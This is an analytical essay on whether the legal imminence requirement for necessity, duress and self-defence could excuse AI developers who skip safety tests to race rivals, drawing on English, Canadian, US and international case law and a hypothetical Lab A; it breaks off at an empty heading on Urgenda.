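# The imminence requirement and distant, speculative threats from rival AI developers

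## The argument from a rival's future lead, and the terms it uses

In everyday morality and criminal law, people who do wrong under a serious threat can sometimes escape blame. A common condition, called the imminence requirement, is that the threatened harm must be about to happen. This matters for artificial intelligence because some AI developers and governments defend risky development by pointing to a threat that is years away. They fear that a rival, usually a Chinese one, will build the most powerful systems first and use them to dominate everyone else. Lawyers and philosophers were debating whether distant threats can excuse or justify wrongdoing long before anyone could build such systems.

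### The argument and the people who make it

In its strongest short form, the argument is that if we hold back, a less careful or more hostile rival will take a decisive lead. That would be worse than the dangers of going fast, so we must accept risks that we would otherwise refuse. A decisive lead is an advantage in AI large enough to let its holder dominate rivals who can no longer catch up. To race is to develop AI faster, and with fewer precautions, than one would if one feared no rival. Someone who argues this way concedes that the risks are real, which makes the argument harder to answer than a plain claim that AI is safe.

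The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject racing but set out the case for it with some care. They find four assumptions in it:

- Someone can soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the best humans in every cognitive domain.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will have a decisive lead.
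- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that lead.
- Some other actor is already racing, or probably will.

They add supporting arguments, two of which bear on timing. Safety research may need the most capable models, so a developer who slows down may also slow that research. And once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI, each advance could speed up the next, letting a modest lead grow into one that nobody can close.

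Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the choice as proponents see it in a table of payoffs, where only the order of the numbers matters. If neither side races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing gives each side a higher payoff whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that the real payoffs look like this, partly because one side's restraint can influence whether the other races.

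*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of competing firms, has a bleaker result. The firms share the risk of catastrophe, but its size does not affect whether any of them deploys or waits. A greater danger even widens the range of conditions under which they deploy at an expected loss. But all this concerns what is rational for the racers. It doesn't follow that racing is permissible, and the prisoner's dilemma table leaves out the payoffs to people outside the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a moral version of the argument also requires the premise that victory for one's own side would be much better for the world.

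Governments make the argument openly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". On 13 September 2026 a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also dismissed the warnings as being about "things that won't happen". That is a different and weaker argument, because it denies the risk. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, came closer to the strong form when he accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing the edge to China would be "a national security threat".

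Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, takes a more divided position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called building AI too fast "reckless" but warned that not building it might hand it to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gives is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". On 6 December he wrote that neither Anthropic nor the US industry should pause unilaterally, though he would back a verifiable global pause that included China (International Business Times, *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development*, 2026).

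In the same essays, Amodei proposes outside evaluators inside each company and limits on the pace of development, but how far he would go depends on the rival. In the scenario he thinks realistic, export controls on chips, better security at the labs and similar measures slow China down "enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies". On that reasoning, a developer can be cautious only to the extent that its lead allows.

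### Justification, excuse and three defences

Someone accused of wrongdoing can offer a justification or an excuse. A *justification* shows that the act was permissible in the circumstances, as when a man breaks his neighbour's window to pull a child out of a smoke-filled room. An *excuse* concedes that the act was wrong but shows that the agent deserves less blame for it, or none. Most people would not hold it against a woman if she screamed at a nurse an hour after her father's death.

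Three defences build on this distinction.

*Necessity* is a defence for someone who does wrong to avert a greater harm. Lawyers also call it "choice of evils" and usually treat it as a justification. H2O's *Necessity and Duress*, a chapter of an open legal casebook, includes the example of a person who drives on a suspended licence to get a loved one to hospital in a life-threatening emergency.

*Duress* is a defence for someone who does wrong because another person threatens serious harm. Most lawyers treat it as an excuse. A shop assistant acts under duress if he empties his employer's till because a robber is holding a knife to him.

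*Self-defence* is the use of force against an attacker to stop an unlawful attack, and it usually counts as a justification. A woman who shoves away a man as he swings a bottle at her is defending herself.

It matters whether a developer offers a justification or an excuse. When Trump or Amodei argues about what the United States ought to do, he is offering a justification: he means that the policy is right. An excuse would be an odd foundation for a policy, because someone who offers one is asking others to forgive a lapse that has already happened, which gives nobody a reason to plan the next one. A lab that said "racing is wrong, but the pressure on us was more than anyone could bear" would be claiming much less than the public statements do, and it would have trouble explaining why it meant to carry on.

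### Lab A and Rival B

In a hypothetical case with made-up numbers, Lab A has a new AI model and can skip a six-month safety test. Skipping the test adds a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe. Lab A fears that Rival B will hold a decisive lead in about three years, and it believes that saving six months could prevent this.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. On that definition, a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe amounts to an expected loss of at least a million lives, so the added risk is not small. Lab A can still argue that skipping the test lowers the total expected harm, because it makes Rival B's lead less likely. If that lead would be exactly as bad as the catastrophe, skipping the test has to cut its chance by more than one percentage point. If the lead would be half as bad, the cut has to exceed two points.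 Lab A may well think that six months would be enough to achieve that.

The sum leaves out Rival B's response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race game. Their choices depended on the opponent's earlier choices and on who was ahead, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The participants were not companies and their choices risked no real catastrophe, so the size of any such effect among real developers is unknown. If the effect does exist among them, Lab A's skipped test could lead Rival B to skip one too, and the added risk would then be more than 1 in 100.

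None of the three defences was designed for a case like Lab A's. Duress fits badly because Rival B has demanded nothing. In the elements of duress that H2O quotes from the criminal law scholar Joshua Dressler, the other person threatens to kill or gravely injure someone *unless* the defendant commits the offence. Leo Katz, in the encyclopedia entry *Excuse: Duress*, notes a similar problem with applying duress to prisoners who break out to escape rape or beatings, since nobody is coercing them into fleeing. Necessity comes closer, because Lab A is essentially claiming that it chose the lesser evil.

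Another reason self-defence fails is that skipping a test does nothing in particular to Rival B. If the catastrophe comes, it will kill people everywhere, nearly all of them bystanders who work for neither developer and have threatened nobody. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of a race "that all humanity could lose".

An example from Katz shows the structure. An escaping prisoner forces a driver at gunpoint to speed down a narrow mountain road. A drunk is lying in the way, the prisoner says he will shoot if the driver stops, and the driver runs the drunk over. Katz thinks the driver might well have a defence of duress, although the traditional common law never allowed it for killing. The drunk, like the people whom Lab A endangers, has done nothing to bring this about. Lab A's position differs from the driver's because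 the threat it faces may or may not materialise in three years' time, and because its own action has a 1-in-100 chance of killing 100 million people.

A defender of Lab A could reply that the same bystanders would suffer under Rival B's domination, so Lab A is endangering them partly for their own sake. Some of them might agree. But nobody has asked them, and some have less to lose from Rival B than others. A person whose country is already dominated by one great power may not care much which power it is, but would die in the catastrophe like everyone else.

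Whether Lab A would act wrongly is a moral question, and the law is useful for it mainly because courts have had to decide, in real cases, how close a threat must be and what else the defendant could have done. Their answers don't transfer automatically, because judges also worry about the effects of a ruling. Katz describes British judges who feared that a duress defence for killing would be a charter for terrorists, and American courts that feared encouraging prison escapes. Those fears are reasons to be strict with defendants in general, but they may have little bearing on whether a particular defendant did wrong. Trump, Johnson and Amodei were making a case to the public, not pleading duress or necessity before a judge.

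### Three questions inside the word "imminent"

Katz also describes a defendant who is told that he will be killed some months later unless he helps a would-be bank robber. Under many criminal codes, he would be denied the defence because the threat is not imminent, and Katz finds it unclear why. Part of the difficulty is that "imminent" conflates three questions that can have different answers.

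One is how soon the harm will come. A loose roof tile above a busy pavement may fall within the minute.

Another is how likely the harm is. The tile may well stay where it is for years, whereas a dam with a steadily widening crack will almost certainly fail, though perhaps not for a decade. Nearness and likelihood often go together, since a near danger has less time to go away, but neither guarantees the other.

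The last is how soon one must act to stop the harm. Someone who has taken an overdose of paracetamol can feel well for a day while the liver damage develops, but the antidote works best in the first eight hours, so they need treatment now even though the serious harm is days away. Philosophers and lawyers who care most about this question favour a *last-chance test*, which depends on whether acting now is the last effective opportunity to avert the harm, however far off it is.

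The last chance to prevent a harm never comes after the harm itself, so if the harm is seconds away, at most seconds remain to prevent it. But as the overdose shows, that last chance can be close even when the harm is far off. A rule that requires the harm to be near will therefore cover many cases in which someone must act at once, but miss some others.

The harm Lab A fears is about three years off. Its likelihood depends on a chain of steps that have not happened yet, which makes it a *speculative threat*. If, for illustration, each of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's four assumptions has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. Lab A would still have to show that skipping the test makes a difference. Estimating the real probabilities would require evidence about AI progress and the rival.

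Lab A's best argument is about when it must act. It can admit that Rival B's lead is distant and uncertain and still maintain that, if it spends the six months on testing, no later effort will close the gap. That is a claim about the next three years of competition, and it could be false even if every fear about Rival B is correct. The six months are a sixth of the three years Lab A thinks it has. The 1-in-100 chance of harm that Lab A would itself create begins when the untested model goes into use.

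## How courts decide whether a threat is imminent

Criminal courts regularly hear arguments like Lab A's. A defendant admits to perjury, smuggling or hijacking, but says that refusing would have led someone to do terrible harm later. For more than fifty years, judges have disagreed about how far in the future that harm can be.

### The steps of the English test

English judges treat duress as a series of conditions. In the Court of Appeal's *R v Brandford & Ors* (2016), Lord Justice Gross went through them in roughly this order:

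1. Someone threatened to kill or seriously injure the defendant, a close relative, or another person for whom the defendant could reasonably feel responsible. A threat to property does not count.
2. The defendant believed in the threat and had reasonable grounds for believing it.
3. The defendant expected the harm to follow immediately, or almost immediately, after a refusal.
4. The defendant had no reasonable way round the threat, such as going to the police.
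5. Fear of the threat drove the defendant to commit the crime, and a sober person of reasonable firmness might have given in as well.
6. The defendant had not courted this kind of pressure by choosing to mix with criminals.

Once there is enough evidence to raise duress, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, so the defendant does not strictly have to prove any of this. But a judge can withhold the defence from the jury if any reasonable jury would have to reject it, and most of the decisions below are about whether a trial judge was right to do so.

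According to *Defences* (2018), the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance to its lawyers, duress is no defence to murder or attempted murder. English courts apply much the same conditions to duress of circumstances, where the danger comes from the situation and nobody is making demands. They mostly treat this defence as the same thing as necessity.

Courts consider two gaps in time, one between the threat and the crime and another between the crime and the threatened harm. An Irish case from the 1930s, *Attorney General v Whelan*, deals with the first. According to a consultation paper on duress and necessity by Ireland's Law Reform Commission (2006), a man with a revolver brought a box of stolen coins to Peter Whelan's house, and Whelan took it in. The Court of Criminal Appeal acquitted him, but held that the threat must be overpowering the defendant's will at the time of the crime. Earlier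 threats do not excuse someone who has since had a "reasonable opportunity for the will to reassert itself". Most arguments about imminence concern the second gap.

### England loosens the rule, then tightens it

In *R v Hudson and Taylor* (1971), two teenage girls were due to identify a man in court. A group warned them that it would cut them up if they did. One of the group, who was known for violence, was sitting in the public gallery when they arrived, and they lied. Prosecutors charged them with perjury, and the trial judge ruled out duress because the threats were not sufficiently "present and immediate". The Court of Appeal disagreed, since the group could have attacked them in the streets of Salford that night.

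In *R v Abdul-Hussain* (1998), the Court of Appeal quotes reasoning that a threat must be "present", meaning that it acts on the defendant's will at the time of the crime, but the injury itself can come later if the defendant has to decide now and cannot stall. The judges also set a limit that bears on Lab A. Someone who commits a crime to remove a threat hanging over them, without being under "immediate and unavoidable pressure", has no defence, because nobody can justify a crime "merely to secure his own peace of mind".

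The defendants in *Abdul-Hussain* had many more steps between them and the harm they feared. They were Shia Muslims from southern Iraq, nearly all fugitives from Saddam Hussein's government, who had outstayed their permission to be in Sudan. They feared that Sudan would hand them over to Iraq for torture and probable execution. On 27 August 1996 they boarded a flight from Khartoum to Amman with plastic knives and plastic mustard bottles, which they disguised as grenades once on board. They seized the plane, which eventually landed at Stansted. The trial judge did not let the jury consider duress. He counted five things that still had to happen before anyone died: detection, arrest, a decision to deport, the deportation itself, and an execution in Iraq.

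The Court of Appeal quashed the hijacking convictions. One of the defence barristers had distinguished three words that the trial judge had treated as synonyms. Harm is *immediate* if nothing comes between it and the victim, and *imminent* if it hangs over someone and is coming soon. A reaction is *spontaneous* if it is not premeditated. The judges held that duress requires an imminent peril, but that the threatened harm need not follow at once and the crime need not be a spontaneous reaction. The length of any delay before the crime or the harm is relevant but not decisive. The judges said that if Anne Frank had stolen a car to escape the Nazis in Amsterdam, English law would not have denied her a defence on the ground that she should have waited for "the Gestapo's knock on the door".

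The judges held only that a jury should have considered whether the hijacking was excusable. They expressed no view on whether it was proportionate.

The trial judge's five steps somewhat resemble the chain of assumptions behind a rival's decisive lead. But the hijackers had much better evidence. An Iraqi court had already sentenced one of them to death, and expert witnesses and Home Office papers described what the regime did to its opponents. Lab A has no such record to cite, because nobody has yet held a decisive lead in AI.

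In *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the country, took the opposite approach. Armed with a knife, Aytach Hasan had forced his way into a house and tried to empty its safe. He said that a violent drug dealer had ambushed him that day and threatened his family, and that an accomplice who claimed to have a gun had driven him to the house. If that was true, the threat was immediate. The appeal was mainly about whether he had exposed himself to the pressure by associating with such people.

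Lord Bingham nevertheless took the opportunity to tighten the timing rule, in passages that the Court of Appeal quoted in *R v Batchelor* (2013). He thought *Hudson and Taylor* had weakened the requirement that the defendant reasonably believe the harm to be "imminent and immediate". He could not accept that a witness in a Manchester courtroom had no chance to avoid complying with a threat that nobody could carry out there and then. He said judges should tell juries clearly that if the defendant did not expect retribution "immediately or almost immediately", there may be little room for doubt that he could have gone to the police or found some other way out.

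Later defendants have found this hard to overcome. William Batchelor, who ran a property company, obtained almost £675,000 in false tax refunds and said that armed men had beaten him and threatened his children. The Court of Appeal accepted that he might have suffered real intimidation, but he could have gone to the police at any time in two and a half years. Olivia Brandford, aged 18, had only one night to do so. Her boyfriend told her in August 2014 that dangerous people were forcing him to sell drugs, and she carried some for him the next day. The Court of Appeal was willing to assume that the threats extended to her, but pointed out that she had gone shopping alone that evening and had herself suggested calling the police.

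The same judgment follows Lord Bingham but also quotes the Anne Frank example without disapproval. The example is probably compatible with his view, because he treated a delay as strong evidence that the defendant could have escaped the threat, and someone hiding from the authorities cannot escape it by going to the police.

### Canada: strict on necessity, loose on duress

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984) concerned a ship carrying marijuana from Colombia to Alaska. The ship developed mechanical trouble in bad weather, and the crew sought safety on the Canadian coast, where it ran aground. The captain feared that the ship would capsize and had the cargo unloaded. The crew were charged with importing drugs into Canada and pleaded necessity, since they had never planned to land there.

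Canadian courts treat this kind of necessity as an excuse, though many lawyers class it as a justification. Justice Dickson wrote in *Perka v The Queen* that it would be unjust to punish someone who had "no other viable or reasonable choice available", although the act was still wrong. He required the peril to be so pressing that anyone's instinct would be to act at once and advising them to wait would be unreasonable. The court upheld an order for a new trial because the trial judge had not properly directed the jury to consider whether the crew had a lawful alternative.

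*R v Latimer* (2001) turned this into the strictest test among the cases discussed here that are still good law. Robert Latimer, a Saskatchewan farmer, killed his twelve-year-old daughter Tracy, who had severe cerebral palsy and was in great pain, shortly before she was due for another operation. The Supreme Court set three conditions for necessity: an imminent peril, no reasonable legal alternative, and proportionality between the harm inflicted and the harm avoided. An imminent peril must be "on the verge of transpiring and virtually certain to occur", not merely foreseeable or even likely. The court found that Latimer met none of the three conditions. There was no emergency, because Tracy's pain was long-standing and the operation did not threaten her life. Her parents could also have chosen better pain relief and a feeding tube.

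Three months later the same court reached the opposite result in a duress case. Marijana Ruzic had flown to Toronto with two kilograms of heroin and a false passport. She said that a man in Belgrade had threatened to harm or kill her mother unless she carried the heroin, and that the Serbian police could not protect her mother. Section 17 of the Criminal Code allowed the defence only for threats of immediate death or bodily harm made by someone present at the crime, but the man who threatened her was on another continent.

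In *R. v. Ruzic (M.)* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down both the immediacy and the presence conditions and upheld Ruzic's acquittal. The court reasoned that the state may punish only voluntary conduct, and that someone without "any realistic choice" has not acted voluntarily in the moral sense. Berger objects in *Emotions and the Veil of Voluntarism* that this describes the defendant's state without judging whether she was to blame for giving in to the threat.

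The judges in *Ruzic* also found a substantial consensus in Canada, England and Australia that strict immediacy was no longer generally part of duress. England departed from that consensus four years later, in *Hasan*.

Canadian law still considers timing in duress cases. LawNow, a Canadian magazine of public legal education, lists the elements of duress that the Supreme Court set out in *R v Ryan* (2013). The threat may be of future harm, but the threat and the harm must be closely connected in time, and there must be no safe avenue of escape. The court also confined duress to people who were threatened to make them commit the offence. Someone who acts against a danger without such a demand needs another defence. In Canada that may well be necessity, which under *Latimer* requires the harm to be nearly certain.

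### The United States and the Rome Statute

For a duress defense, American federal courts commonly require an immediate threat of death or serious injury, a well-grounded fear that the threatener will carry it out, and no reasonable opportunity to escape. *United States v Contento-Pachon* (1984) shows how broadly "immediate" can be interpreted. Juan Manuel Contento-Pachon, a taxi driver from Bogotá, flew to Los Angeles with 129 balloons of cocaine in his stomach. He said that a trafficker had recited details of his private life and told him that his wife and small child would die if he refused. The trial judge excluded his evidence of duress, ruling that the threat was not immediate and that he could have escaped it.

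The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that ruling. It distinguished the threats against the defendant from vague threats of possible future harm, because the trafficker knew where the family lived and had said that people would watch him throughout the journey. The defendant believed that the Bogotá police were corrupt, and to escape he would have had to leave his home and job and flee with his family. A jury could therefore accept his defence. Under Lord Bingham's approach, the defendant's long journey would have counted heavily against him.

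Section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for the states, has no separate imminence requirement. It excuses a person who committed a crime because of force, or a threat of force, that "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation would have been unable to resist" (quoted in Katz, *Excuse*). A jury can still consider a long delay before the threatened harm, since a firm person resists a remote threat more easily, but delay alone does not defeat the defence.

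Section 3.02, on choice of evils, has no timing condition either. It justifies conduct the actor believes necessary to avoid a harm or evil, provided this harm is greater than the one the law is trying to prevent. The belief need not be reasonable, but if the actor was reckless or negligent in judging the act necessary, the defence fails for any offence that requires only recklessness or negligence. Many states adopted the code selectively. New York's duress statute, for example, follows section 2.09 closely but restores the word "imminent".

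Article 31(1)(d) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers duress. The conduct must result from a threat of "imminent death or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm", whether from other people or from circumstances beyond the person's control. The person must act "necessarily and reasonably" to avoid the threat and must not intend to cause a greater harm. "Continuing" suggests a looser standard than immediate harm, and German law has a related idea of a lasting danger that may turn into harm at any time.

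But the court has read the article narrowly. Its leading case is that of Dominic Ongwen, who was abducted as a child by the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda and became one of its commanders. The trial judges held in 2021 that serious harm must be ongoing or about to happen, and that even a constantly raised probability of danger is not enough. They convicted him, and the appeal judges upheld the convictions the following year.

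| Law | Wording on timing | Strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, statutory duress before *Ruzic* | Immediate harm, from a person who is present | Strictest, until the Supreme Court struck it down |
| Canada, necessity (*Latimer*, 2001) | "on the verge of transpiring and virtually certain to occur" | Very strict |
| England, duress (*Hasan*, 2005) | "immediately or almost immediately" after refusal | Strict |
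| International Criminal Court, Article 31(1)(d) | "imminent death or … continuing or imminent serious bodily harm" | Strict as the judges apply it |
| US Ninth Circuit, duress (*Contento-Pachon*, 1984) | An immediate threat | Strict wording, flexible application |
| England, duress (*Abdul-Hussain*, 1998) | Imminent peril, but the harm may come later | Fairly loose; *Hasan* tightened it |
| Canada, duress (*Ruzic*, 2001; *Ryan*, 2013) | Present or future harm, closely connected in time to the threat | Fairly loose |
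| Model Penal Code, sections 2.09 and 3.02 | None | Loosest |

### Lab A under the strictest and the loosest tests

Suppose a law requires developers to run the six-month safety test, so that Lab A commits an offence by skipping it. The ordinary defence of duress is not available to Lab A, because it requires someone to have demanded the crime itself, and Rival B has demanded nothing. In *R v Cole* (1994), which the CPS's guidance describes, a loan shark threatened a man with violence unless he repaid a debt, and the man robbed building societies to find the money. The defence failed because the loan shark had demanded the money but had not told him to commit a crime. Lab A would therefore have to rely on the defence of necessity.

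*Latimer* sets the strictest surviving test in the table, and Lab A fails its first condition, imminent peril, in two ways. A lead that is three years off is not on the verge of happening. It is also not virtually certain, because even if each of the four assumptions behind it had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be only about 24 per cent. The court would not need to consider alternatives or proportionality. Judges have often rejected the defences of nuclear and climate protesters in a similar way.

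The delay would be less of an obstacle under *Abdul-Hussain*, but in English law the feared harm must be death or serious injury. Lab A would have to argue that Rival B would use its lead to kill or seriously injure people, which is a fifth assumption.

Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code removes these obstacles. A harm three years away can count, and so can political domination without violence. Lab A would also have a chance on the comparison of evils, since it can argue that skipping the test lowers the total expected harm.

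The claim fails the necessity requirement because of the rule about careless judgement. Recklessness is normally enough for an offence like Lab A's, which amounts to exposing people to a deadly risk. So an honest belief that it had to skip the test would not protect Lab A if it formed that belief recklessly. Lab A would need to have seriously considered whether a shorter test, more computing power or an agreement with Rival B could have achieved the same result. In the example, Lab A has only a belief that saving six months could prevent the lead, which isn't enough when the added risk amounts to an expected loss of at least a million lives.

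A judge might reject Lab A's defense even sooner. Section 3.02 does not apply if the legislature plainly meant to exclude the justification, and lawmakers who require a safety test in a competitive industry presumably know that developers worry about their rivals. The legislature's intent matters less to the moral question, since lawmakers can weigh the risks badly.

Under section 3.02, Lab A could at least try to repair its case by gathering evidence about Rival B and about its own alternatives. Under *Latimer*, it could only wait until Rival B's lead was virtually certain and about to arrive. By then, on Lab A's own account, it would be too late to prevent that lead.

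## Far-off and uncertain dangers in court

*Latimer* requires a harm to be both close and almost certain, so it does not show which of the two matters more. Other courts have had to consider closeness and certainty separately, because the dangers in their cases were large, years away and disputed. These cases involved a damaged river, nuclear accidents, climate change and, in 2026, human extinction through AI.

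### Necessity between states

A state that breaks a treaty can plead necessity, much as a defendant can in a criminal court. The modern rule is Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts whom the UN General Assembly elects, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and arbitrators treat much of their content as customary law. Under Article 25, a state can rely on necessity only if it meets all these conditions:

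- A grave and imminent peril threatens one of its essential interests.
- Breaking the obligation is the only way to protect that interest.
- The breach does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
- The obligation itself does not rule out a plea of necessity.
- The state did not contribute to the situation.

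The commission's commentary gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. When other attempts to contain the spill failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the oil left on board. Oil was already spilling, so nobody needed to argue about whether the danger was near or certain.

Hungary's case was much harder. In 1977 it agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube for electricity, flood control and navigation. In February 1989 it signed a protocol to speed the project up. Three months later it suspended its works at Nagymaros, and it later abandoned them, along with part of its share of the works upstream at Gabčíkovo. Czechoslovakia responded by damming the river on its own territory in October 1992 and sending 80 to 90 per cent of the water down a canal to its power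 plant. After Czechoslovakia split, Slovakia took its place in the dispute, which went to the International Court of Justice.

Hungary said it had stopped work because of a "state of ecological necessity". It feared that the Nagymaros dam would erode the riverbed downstream and threaten Budapest's drinking water. Around Gabčíkovo, it expected the project to spoil the groundwater and harm the plants and animals of the Szigetköz, a stretch of the Danube's flood plain.

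In *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice applied a 1980 draft of what became Article 25, whose conditions were nearly the same as the final version's. The judges readily accepted that the environment was an essential interest of Hungary, but found that Hungary's doubts about the dams, however serious, did not prove that a peril existed. They said that imminence means immediacy or proximity and "goes far beyond the concept of 'possibility'". But they added that a long-term peril might still count as imminent once a state had established that its arrival, "however far off it might be", was still certain and inevitable.

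The judges presumably used "inevitable" to mean that the peril will arrive unless the state acts, since nobody can avert a literally inevitable peril and breaking a treaty to try would be pointless. On that reading, their remark allows something like the last-chance test, but only where the state can prove what will happen if it does nothing.

Hungary could not prove that the dams posed an imminent danger. The judges wrote that the dangers from the reservoir at Nagymaros were mostly long-term and "above all" uncertain, because they depended on how the power plant upstream would operate, which the two countries had not yet settled. At Gabčíkovo, the judges found that the damage would come from slow natural processes and, "more importantly", was again uncertain. Both times they gave more weight to the uncertainty than to how far off the dangers were. Hungary's own evidence weakened its case,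 because in June 1989 a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported that trustworthy forecasts would need at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were finished.

The standard looks harsh, since Hungary could have had a reliable forecast only by building the project it feared and watching it for five years. The commission's commentary on Article 25 is a little more forgiving: some uncertainty about the future need not defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Hungary would probably still have lost, because its experts were saying that they did not yet know.

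Hungary also lost on two other conditions. First, breaking the treaty was not its only way to protect itself. It could have tipped gravel into the river below the dam to offset erosion, or treated river water for Budapest. Treatment would have cost more, but the judges did not regard cost as decisive. Negotiations that might have changed the project were also under way. Second, Hungary had helped cause the situation by agreeing to the project when many studies already existed and by asking to speed it up shortly before stopping. So the remark about distant perils did not decide the case, and the judges never had to say how much proof would be enough.

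Suppose Lab A's government has signed a treaty requiring developers to run the six-month safety test, then lets Lab A skip it and defends the breach with Lab A's argument. Avoiding domination by a foreign power is surely an essential interest, and the three-year gap would not necessarily defeat the plea. But the government would have to establish that Rival B's lead was coming, and the illustrative chance of that was only about 24 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, each of the four assumptions behind the lead would need a probability of about 97 per cent, and even 90 per cent is some way short of "certain and inevitable".

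The other conditions would be at least as difficult. The government would need to show that export controls, a shorter test or an agreement with Rival B's government could not avert the danger, even if they cost more. If its own companies' haste had pushed Rival B to speed up, the government would have contributed to the situation. It would also be exposing every other country to a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe, which seems clearly to impair an essential interest of the international community as a whole. The commission added that interest after its 1980 draft, which mentioned only the interests of the state to which the obligation was owed.

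The government also could not settle any of this by declaring that it was convinced, because the judges held that a state pleading necessity "is not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions. Hungary also conceded that even if its plea succeeded, it would owe its partner compensation. Lab A's government would find it hard to make the same concession, since nobody could compensate the victims of a catastrophe on that scale.

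### Protesters at power plants, banks and pipelines

People who plead necessity because of distant dangers are usually protesters. In October 1977 a group blocked the gate of the Vermont Yankee nuclear power plant, which had shut down for repairs and refuelling, to stop workers from restarting it. Prosecutors charged them with trespass. The trial judge refused to let them argue necessity, and the Vermont Supreme Court upheld that decision in *State v Warshow* (1979).

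The majority dealt with two kinds of danger separately. The judges reasoned that low-level radiation and nuclear waste were long-term hazards, and that they were not imminent because the protesters had time to do something other than break the law. A nuclear accident, by contrast, could happen as soon as the plant restarted, but the protesters had offered to prove only that one was possible. The judges would not extend the defence to "speculative and uncertain dangers" and limited it to harm that was "reasonably certain to occur".

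One judge dissented because he read the protesters' offer of evidence as including a claim that the plant was dangerous that very day, and he thought a jury should have heard it. Another judge agreed with the result, but on the ground that lawmakers had already weighed the risks of nuclear power and chosen to allow it.

The majority's treatment of accidents creates a problem when a harm is unlikely but enormous. A 1-in-100 chance of a meltdown is not "reasonably certain", however large the disaster would be. Someone who blocked a gate to prevent a 1-in-100 chance of a million deaths would have no defence in Vermont, though many people would think the act was right. The same rule excludes Lab A's plea, which also rests on the size of the harm, because a lead with a 24 per cent chance is not reasonably certain either.

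Climate change is a better test of whether a danger's certainty can make up for its distance in time. Scientists have strong evidence that continued emissions will do serious harm, though much of that harm is decades away. In November 2018, activists dressed as tennis players staged a match inside a Credit Suisse branch in Lausanne. They wanted the bank to stop financing fossil fuels and the tennis player Roger Federer to end his sponsorship deal with it. Article 17 of the Swiss Criminal Code allows an otherwise criminal act that protects someone from an immediate danger, if there is no other way to avert the danger and the interest protected is more valuable than the one harmed.

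In January 2020 a local judge in Switzerland acquitted twelve climate activists. He held that the danger was imminent, because Swiss economic and political measures were too weak to stop the warming, and that the protest was a necessary and proportionate response. A cantonal appeal court reversed the acquittals that September, and in May 2021 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the appeal court's rejection of the necessity defence. The federal judges defined an imminent danger as one about to strike within a short time. They added that the defence protects particular people's interests, and that the activists could not point to any specific interest under threat because the hazards of a warming climate could hit anyone, anywhere, at any time.

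Neither certainty nor the number of people in danger helped the activists. This seems perverse, since it means a plea of necessity can rest on a threat to one neighbour but not on a threat to everybody. The practical reason for such a rule is that, if danger to the public were enough, anyone with a serious political cause could ask a criminal court to rule on it. Lab A would meet the same objection, because it wants to protect a whole population from Rival B.

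An American court was much more permissive. In October 2016 Ken Ward, who had campaigned on the environment for decades, cut his way into a pipeline facility in Washington State and closed a valve on a line carrying oil from Canada's tar sands. Activists closed valves in three other states the same day, and their colleagues phoned the pipeline companies beforehand so that the companies could shut the pipelines down safely. The trial judge excluded Ward's evidence for necessity, and a jury convicted him of burglary.

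In *State v Ward* (2019), the Washington Court of Appeals reversed the conviction, ruling that Ward had a constitutional right to put his necessity defence to a jury. In Washington, this defence has four elements. The defendant must reasonably believe that the crime is necessary to avoid or reduce a harm, that harm must be greater than the harm of breaking the law, the defendant must not have caused the threat, and there must be no reasonable legal alternative. Imminence is not among them. Ward had offered evidence about the dangers of climate change and about his years of lawful campaigning, which he said had failed. The judges thought a jury could find his beliefs reasonable, but their ruling left it free to reject his defence.

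A developer in Lab A's position could therefore get further in Washington than in Vermont or Switzerland. But it would then have to persuade a jury that it had no reasonable alternative and that the harm it sought to avoid outweighed the harm it risked. Ward had interrupted the flow of oil, and his colleagues had taken steps to make the shutdown safe. Lab A, by contrast, wants to skip its safety precaution, and it would be asking the jury to approve a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe.

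### What "immediate" meant in *Urgenda*

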